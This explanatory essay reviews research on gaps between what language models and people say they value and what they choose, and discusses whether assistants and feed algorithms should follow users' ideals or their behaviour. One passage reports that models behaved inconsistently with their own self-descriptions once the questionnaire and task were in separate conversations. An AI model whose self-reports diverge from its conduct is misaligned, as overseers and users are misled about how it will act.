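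The higher correlation is therefore partly a result of selection. A model's firm priorities tend to carry over into its choices, but the correlation provides little information about the close conflicts that the model did not settle, which are often the ones a developer most needs to know about. Among 16 models with a published capability score, more capable ones had higher correlations under this procedure, but only one of the two statistical tests was significant.

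Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas had the opposite effect because too few decisions remained. Some Mistral models gave neutral answers to almost all of them, and Gemma-3-4B called the two actions equal about 70% of the time. If a model chooses an action in only 2% of the dilemmas, its ranking of 16 values depends on 60 choices. Those choices may also be unusual, perhaps because one of the actions was plainly unacceptable regardless of the values listed for it. A correlation near zero in this version mainly reflects how few choices the model made, so it isn't evidence that the model acts against its values.

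"It depends" is often the best answer to a general question about honesty and kindness, but an assistant that has read Ruth's speech has to reply. Forced choices are closer to that situation than general questions are, although they make weak preferences look firm.

### Reminding a model of its values

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to make models' choices match their stated values by putting each model's stated ranking in its instructions. The prompt defined all 16 values and told the model to find the highest-ranked value behind each action, then choose the action whose value ranked higher. A few small models became slightly more consistent, but many became less so, including all the Claude models tested. In earlier work they cite, a similar reminder improved agreement by about 23% with three values and by about 4% with six.

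The models may have ignored the instruction or disagreed with the researchers' list of which values supported which action. The instruction also relied on a ranking alone, so a model that weighed the amounts at stake would sometimes be right not to follow it.

Giving models numerical weights doesn't solve this either. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on simplified medical diagnoses. Each model estimated the probability that a patient had a disease and separately decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The researchers used these answers to infer how bad the model seemed to consider a missed disease compared with a false alarm.

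Leaving deferral aside, someone who thinks a missed disease is k times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose whenever the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + k). A model whose stated k is 9 should diagnose above 10%. If it diagnoses only above 25%, its choices imply a k of 3. Yamin and colleagues found that the models' choices were fairly coherent, but that all of them had trouble describing the trade-off behind those choices. They also had trouble adopting a different one when told to. The method relies on the models' own probability estimates, though the results changed little when the researchers obtained those estimates in other ways.

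This is stronger evidence of a gap than most of the earlier comparisons, because the statement and the choices concern the same trade-off in the same units.

### How much of the gap comes from measurement

The share of the gap that comes from forced ranking varies between studies. For Llama-3.1-405B, the rise from 0.2 to 0.7 means that the squared differences between its two rankings fell by about 60%, although its choices in the dilemmas stayed the same. More than half of the model's original gap therefore came from forcing it to rank values among which it had no firm preference. Mahajan and colleagues chose this model as an example of a large improvement, so the share is probably smaller for many other models.

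The way models are tested can also hide a gap between what they say and what they do. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models questionnaires about their intentions and attitudes in particular tasks, followed by the tasks themselves. One task tested whether a model would give in to other people's opinions. When the questionnaire and task were in the same conversation, answers and behaviour had an average correlation of 0.40 across three tasks. In separate conversations, the link disappeared for nine of the 11 models. For giving in to others, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07. The models described themselves similarly in both conditions, but behaved differently when the conversation did not include their earlier answers. A developer who put the questionnaire and task in one conversation would have seen consistency that users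 would not get.

Other mismatches are hard to interpret because models' self-ratings and their choices are measured on scales that aren't comparable. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models how impulsive their advice was, then had them advise users in realistic situations. To avoid cases with an obvious right answer, they used only situations where fewer than 70% of people agreed. All the models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. These results don't necessarily conflict, because many people also chose the impulsive action in these situations, so a rate slightly above half isn't necessarily impulsive. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait also often didn't show more of it than other models did, and this mismatch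 doesn't depend on comparing the two scales.

### Where the comparison with people holds

The principle of compatibility seems to apply to models as well as people. In the same-conversation test by Kocielnik and colleagues, specific statements such as "I intend to flip cards carefully" predicted behaviour in a card game, while broad personality traits predicted almost nothing on any of the three tasks. The average of 0.40 for specific statements is within the range usually found for people's intentions. But the researchers obtained it by varying each model's settings and instructions, which is not the same as variation between people.

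Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models and 47 Americans a standard values questionnaire and asked them to choose actions in situations taken from Reddit posts. Stated values and choices correlated at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people, but each comparison covered only ten values, so the difference between these figures means little. Both correlations may be low because language models wrote the action meant to express each value, and some values probably produced better advice than others. People and models who picked the most sensible advice would then appear to share values, whatever they had said in the questionnaire. This would also help to explain why the average person's pattern of choices correlated at 0.99 with the average model's.

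Individual people differ from one another far more than models do. The correlation between two people's choices ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, while every pair of models, whether American or Chinese, correlated at 0.99 or more. Researchers who study people mostly ask whether those who care more about a value also act on it more. That question has little use when models are this similar. A developer instead needs to know whether a model's usual trade-off is the intended one.

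The causes of the gap between stated values and choices differ between people and models too. Forgetting and changes of mind can't explain the gap in tests with no delay between the question and the choice. Planning helps forgetful people, but reminding a model of its own values in the prompt, the nearest equivalent, often made it less consistent.

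## Whether a system should follow ideals or choices

When a language model's stated values differ from its choices, its developers can compare both with the specification they wrote. There is no such specification for a user. If a user tells an assistant that she values privacy but then shares her data freely, the assistant has to follow either her stated value or her behavior, and measuring the gap between them more accurately won't settle which.

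Whether a mismatch between stated values and choices is an error depends on what the system is for. Suppose Ruth says she wants to read serious news but usually opens celebrity gossip. A model that only has to predict her next click should predict the gossip, even if she regrets it afterwards. An assistant that acts for her needs more than an accurate prediction, because knowing that she will watch videos until two in the morning is no reason to queue up the next one. A developer who sets rules for millions of people also has to consider how users affect one another. A feed could give every user the posts they want and leave them all with a lower opinion of their political opponents.

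A system that only makes predictions should use whatever evidence predicts best. The disagreement over whether to follow people's ideals or their choices is mostly about systems that act for people or set rules for them.

### Choices and their costs

The main reason for following choices is that making one means giving something up, as Ruth does when she picks a setting or spends $50. She can state a value without giving up anything.

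Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Beware Far Values* goes further and argues that the ideals themselves are distorted. "Near" and "far" refer to concrete and abstract thinking in construal level theory.

1. In near choices, such as what to have for lunch, people strike roughly the right balance between basic values and practical constraints.
2. In far choices, such as national policy, they give basic values much more weight.
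3. Basic values don't in fact matter much more in far choices.
4. People therefore give basic values too much weight in far choices.

Hanson adds that far choices involve at least as many relevant details as near ones, yet people judge them by simple associations with a value. He thinks the resulting errors partly cancel out when people hold opposing values, but that society ends up with far too much of anything everyone agrees is good, such as medicine or education. In an earlier passage, which Econlib (2009) quotes, he warned against "the easy confidence of advising worlds far from your knowledge or consequence". Interviewing Ruth about her ideals encourages her to give that kind of advice to her future self.

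The multilab replication weakens the second premise, because distance alone barely changed how people described actions. But the argument requires only that general questions lead people to neglect constraints, whatever the reason. The students who planned a distant week seem to have neglected them.

Hanson's readers mostly attacked the first premise. In the comments on Overcoming Bias, one pointed out that people get drunk the night before exams and put off opening a retirement account even when their employer would add free money. Another objected that Hanson's near choices were all trivial, and asked about taking a bribe that is on offer. One reply was that such people may be putting some basic values ahead of others, rather than practical constraints ahead of values. That reply saves the premise but makes it very hard to test, because almost any choice can be redescribed as expressing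 some value. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that choices are better evidence of what someone wants when the consequences arrive quickly and the person has had many chances to adjust. People who choose lunch every day soon find out whether they chose badly, while people who neglect their pensions find out decades later.

### Ideals and regret

The case for following ideals starts with choices that people regret. If Ruth regrets a choice even though nothing about it surprised her, she presumably doesn't want help repeating it. An assistant that copies her behaviour will sometimes work against her, and would do better to follow what she endorses when she thinks about it.

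Some of the best evidence that such regret is common comes from an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, which *Recommended Selves* (2026) describes. The researchers let people set screen time limits on their phones that they could not easily override. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept them through the final weeks. They gave up the option of scrolling later, so they were doing more than describing an ideal. Someone who trusts only choices that involve a sacrifice should therefore accept that these people wanted to use their phones less, even though their earlier phone records suggested otherwise.

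Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, took the idea much further in 2004 with a proposal called coherent extrapolated volition. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the person they wish to be. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's extrapolated wishes, but only where those wishes agree.

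Each part of that definition takes the assistant further from anything it can check. If Ruth installs a messaging app because she wrongly believes it is encrypted, the assistant can tell her and see whether she changes her mind. It can't observe what she would want after a thousand years of thought, or if she were less impulsive. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that it is far from clear how to apply such abstract principles. An assistant could also justify overruling Ruth by appealing to what a wiser version of her would want.

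Values can change for reasons other than better information too. Suppose Ruth takes up a new way of life and comes to care less about money. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that her new preferences need not be more rational or better informed than her old ones. Extrapolating from her old preferences and from her new ones could then give different answers, and there would be no further fact to decide between them.

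Defenders of ideals can give up most of the extrapolation and still deny that behaviour is the final word. A system can correct Ruth's factual mistakes, ask her again when she has had time to think, and let her set limits on herself, as the phone users did. It then doesn't have to defer to a guess about what an idealized Ruth would want. This works for one user who can answer, but it does much less for Yudkowsky's original purpose, because nobody can ask humanity as a whole whether the extrapolation is right.

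### Preferences formed by the question

Both arguments assume that Ruth already has a preference, and that either her words or her choices reflect it more accurately. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people often form a preference only when something prompts them to. They cite experiments in which people judged a medical treatment more favourably after reading how many patients survive than after reading how many die, although the probabilities were the same. People's preferences also depend on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. After choosing, people often come to like the chosen option more, especially if they had no strong preference before.

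If Ruth had no settled view until someone asked, her interview answers and her phone settings came from different procedures, and neither is a distorted copy of the other. Asking her would then also influence what she wants. Kanwal and Tran conclude that developers should regulate how a system changes what people want, not just how well it satisfies those wants. They say the changes should be coherent, based on accurate beliefs, free of manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection.

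Timothy Graham of Queensland University of Technology describes a randomised experiment with 4,965 X users in the US, in which the platform's algorithm made users' political opinions more conservative. An assistant that learned those users' views afterwards would partly be learning the algorithm's effect on them.

However, questions can't create preferences from nothing. Attitudes towards a specific act predict fairly well whether people do it, so something must carry over from the question to the act. And if nothing existed before the question, a manipulative question would have nothing to distort, so it would be hard to explain what is wrong with it.

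Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer an account that avoids both problems. They suggest that people first evaluate the options by several separate values, then weigh those values against each other as far as they can, and then decide. On this account, people have the values before they are asked, but may not have settled how much of one they would give up for another. Ruth can care about her savings and her friends before anyone asks, and still have no fixed number of dinners she would give up for $100. What people construct when asked would then be mainly the trade-off, which an assistant needs to know.

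Kanwal and Tran can also explain what is wrong with manipulation, because they judge a preference by the process that formed it instead of comparing it with an earlier one. But one of their tests is whether the person would endorse the change on reflection, so they still rely partly on ideals.

### Norms and reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. They argue that preferences come from values and reasons, and can change over time or conflict between situations. Sometimes a person has no preference between two very different options, and sometimes what they want would harm someone. Even a perfect record of a person's preferences would not determine what an assistant should do in these cases.

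They propose aligning each system with standards that suit its role and that the people it affects should negotiate. For an AI assistant, they suggest the ideal of a good human assistant. An AI that met this ideal would stay uncertain about what Ruth wants and avoid carrying her preferences from one context into another without good reason. It would leave hard choices to her, put her values ahead of passing requests that conflict with them, and refuse to harm others for her. They accept that matching preferences is good enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to weigh quality against cost.

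Later work puts more emphasis on reasons. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026), a review of this research, describes a distinction that Edelman and colleagues drew in 2025 between thin and thick values. A thin value records what someone wants with little justification, while a thick value includes why it deserves to guide behaviour. "Show me more of this" is thin, and a system that follows it can't distinguish interest from addiction or manipulation. "Show me both sides of a dispute, so that I can vote sensibly" includes a reason the system can apply to posts Ruth has never seen.

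Norms can conflict just as preferences do. "Respect her values" and "respect her freedom to decide" require different things when Ruth says she wants to save and then asks to spend. A developer who writes down only those two norms leaves the trade-off to the model, as the developers of early constitutions did. The negotiation also requires people to take part, and Li warns that this puts the burden on communities, so those with fewer resources to organize participation might end up with systems that fit them less well.

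But people can agree on a procedure without agreeing on the outcome. They may differ over how much Ruth should save and still agree that her assistant shouldn't hide a transfer from her, should keep to limits she has set, and should ask before making a large payment she can't reverse. Accountants already work under rules like these. The approach suits an assistant better than a social media feed, which has to rank hundreds of posts without asking about each one.

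### Evidence from social media feeds

Social media has been a large-scale test of following users' choices. Companies' recommender systems, which select and rank posts for each user, learn mostly from engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared engagement with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 US Twitter users installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

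Compared with the latest tweets, those picked by the engagement ranking expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations, or SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD). They also made readers feel worse about those opponents (0.17 SD). Users still said they wanted the ranking's picks slightly more overall (0.06 SD), but among political tweets they wanted its picks less than the latest ones (0.18 SD). Engagement was therefore a fair guide to what users said they wanted in general, but it was misleading on politics, a subject that makes people angry.

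Milli and colleagues then simulated a timeline based on users' stated preferences. They ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by whether the user had answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no", and kept the top ten. This timeline was less angry and less partisan than the engagement timeline. It was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side, and less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. When asked what they want to see, people may ask for less abuse of themselves but not of others.

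When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards opponents, the timeline became much less hostile without showing users more of their own side. In effect, they applied a social norm only where users were indifferent. It is uncertain how well this would work on a real platform, because the simulation had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, and about half of those had been selected for engagement.

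Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested both policies. They first asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read each of 52 news articles, and trained models to predict both ratings from people's reactions to other articles. In the main study, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles. Each was then recommended one of the remaining ten, chosen because it had the highest predicted "actual" rating, because it had the highest predicted "ideal" rating, or at random. All participants eventually read the recommended article, whether or not they chose to.

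The table compares the two kinds of personal recommendation for the 2,504 people for whom they differed. Every row except the first uses a seven-point scale. The effect sizes are calculated from the published test statistics, assuming groups of equal size. Positive values favour ideal preferences.

| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% | |
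| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 | −0.26 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 | 0.37 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 | 0.20 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 | 0.09 |

People given ideal recommendations were also willing to pay about 19% more for the service. Khambatta and colleagues conclude that following ideals would benefit users, but that depends on how one measures benefit. People enjoyed the ideal recommendations less and chose them less often. These recommendations were more likely to offer personal finance tips than a paternity scandal, and someone who thinks they ought to read about finance may say it did them good because they expected it to. Nobody checked whether readers managed their money any better. The higher willingness to pay is harder to dismiss, though participants named a price without having to pay it.

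Neither study compared abstract values with concrete choices. The statements were about particular tweets and articles, so a difference in specificity can't explain why people clicked on things they did not endorse. Their behavior is closer to that of the phone users who needed a binding limit.

A newer study did start from abstract values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 US users of X about 19 values and compared the answers with the posts in the users' feeds. Posts from accounts users followed tended to reflect the users' values. But the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with those values than posts that fitted them, according to Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026). Comparing general values with single posts could weaken a correlation to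 zero, but that alone wouldn't make it negative.

The researchers trace the problem to replies, which people often write because they disagree. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but seem to have had an outsized influence on the algorithm, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The study was observational, so it doesn't prove this, but X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, supported the explanation. He said that predicting replies had been the largest cause of enraging posts, and that giving replies to friends' posts 15 times the weight had reduced such posts by an order of magnitude. If he is right, X improved its feed without asking users about their values, by recognizing that an angry reply to a post doesn't mean the user wants more like it.

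Ranking by stated values would change feeds a great deal. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let users set a weight for each value and used a language model to label the values in each post. Across 188 re-ranked feeds, the new order had an average Kendall's τ of 0.06 with the engagement order, meaning the two agreed on only about 53% of pairs of posts, compared with 50% for unrelated orders. In blind comparisons, users could tell which feed followed their values, but this became harder as they combined more values. Recognizing a feed does not show that users are better off with it, and Epstein has warned that such feeds could become echo chambers.

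People make more balanced choices when they have to fill a feed themselves. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 young adults to select news for an invented person. The participants put accuracy and diversity first but also included posts that this person would find entertaining or relevant. The researchers chose participants because their own clicks didn't match their stated preferences, so the study can't show how common that mismatch is. But it suggests that people who endorse quality in general don't want a feed that maximizes it.

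Ranking rules applied to all users have had small effects so far. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 Facebook, Reddit and X users to their usual feeds or one of five alternatives for six months. The alternatives promoted material such as constructive posts and reliable news. Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two US parties by about 0.03 SD. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X, and reported slightly fewer positive experiences. Part of the benefit went to society, but the drawbacks fell on users, so evidence about what individual users prefer can't settle whether the change was worthwhile.

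Systems that learn from choices can also undo an attempt to promote an ideal. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that showed some users clips of celebrities urging them to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the week of the campaign, and total use stayed higher for weeks afterwards. According to the researchers, many users liked celebrity videos but had seen few of them, and the algorithm learned of this interest from their reactions to the reminders, then recommended more celebrity videos.

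Luo and colleagues describe this as a better match between videos and users' true preferences, which is correct if choices define those preferences. But if the users wanted to sleep, the algorithm had become better at keeping them awake. We would expect more late-night viewing in either case, so behaviour alone can't show which description is right.

### An assistant for someone who wants to save

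Suppose Ruth asks an assistant to manage her spending and says she wants to save $400 a month. Over the past six months, she has saved an average of $100 a month. Her largest optional expenses were $250 a month on dinners with friends and $180 a month on things she ordered late at night. At 11 p.m. one night, she asks the assistant to buy a $120 coat.

| What the assistant follows | What it does | When it asks |
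|---|---|---|
| Her choices | Budgets for $100 of savings and buys the coat | When a purchase is unlike anything in her record |
| Her ideals | Moves $400 to savings on payday and holds the order until morning | When it doubts that she would still want $400 if she saw what it would cost her |
| Neither, because the question shapes the answer | Describes the options in several ways and starts with an amount that is easy to change | When different wordings lead her to different answers |
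| Norms for a good assistant | Keeps her bills covered, applies only limits she has agreed to, and otherwise buys the coat | Before it overrides a request or a limit |

If a bank only wanted to forecast Ruth's balance, it should expect her to save about $100, whichever of these policies is right. It couldn't use any one customer's figure to set a default for all of them. A $400 transfer would leave some unable to pay rent, so customers would at least need an easy way to change or refuse it.

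The policies differ less if Ruth can commit herself in advance. A reader of Overcoming Bias suggested that people's ideals can influence their later choices if they set a penalty for breaking them, as when they bet on losing weight. Ruth could set up an automatic transfer, or tell the assistant to hold all orders placed after ten until the next day. Either way, she would be choosing to act on her ideal, and an assistant following agreed norms could enforce that choice too. But she might set the limit without thinking about winter coats, so she needs a way to lift it that takes a little effort.

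The assistant can't ask about everything, or Ruth might as well manage the money herself. A simple rule is to ask when:

chance of being wrong × cost of the mistake > cost of interrupting her

Suppose there is a 20% chance that she would object to a transfer, and that an interruption is as bad for her as losing $1. If reversing the transfer would take about $1 worth of her time and trouble, the expected loss is $0.20, and the assistant should make the transfer and tell her afterwards. If the money goes into an account with a $50 penalty for early withdrawal, the expected loss is $10, and the assistant should ask first. But the rule doesn't define what counts as a mistake. Buying the coat may be right by her record and wrong by her stated goal, so a disagreement between the two is a reason to raise the estimated chance of being wrong.

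The assistant could tell her that saving another $300 a month would mean giving up all her late-night orders and about half her dinners, and ask which of these she would give up. The wording matters because "Do you really want to save $400?" would only get her to repeat the ideal. Asked about the specific sacrifices, she might say she could do without the orders but wants to keep the dinners. That would bring her savings to $280 a month, which is neither her stated goal nor a figure in her bank records. Since people often answer differently when asked again, the assistant should start with a transfer she can cancel, and check after a month or two whether she would still rather keep the dinners than save more.
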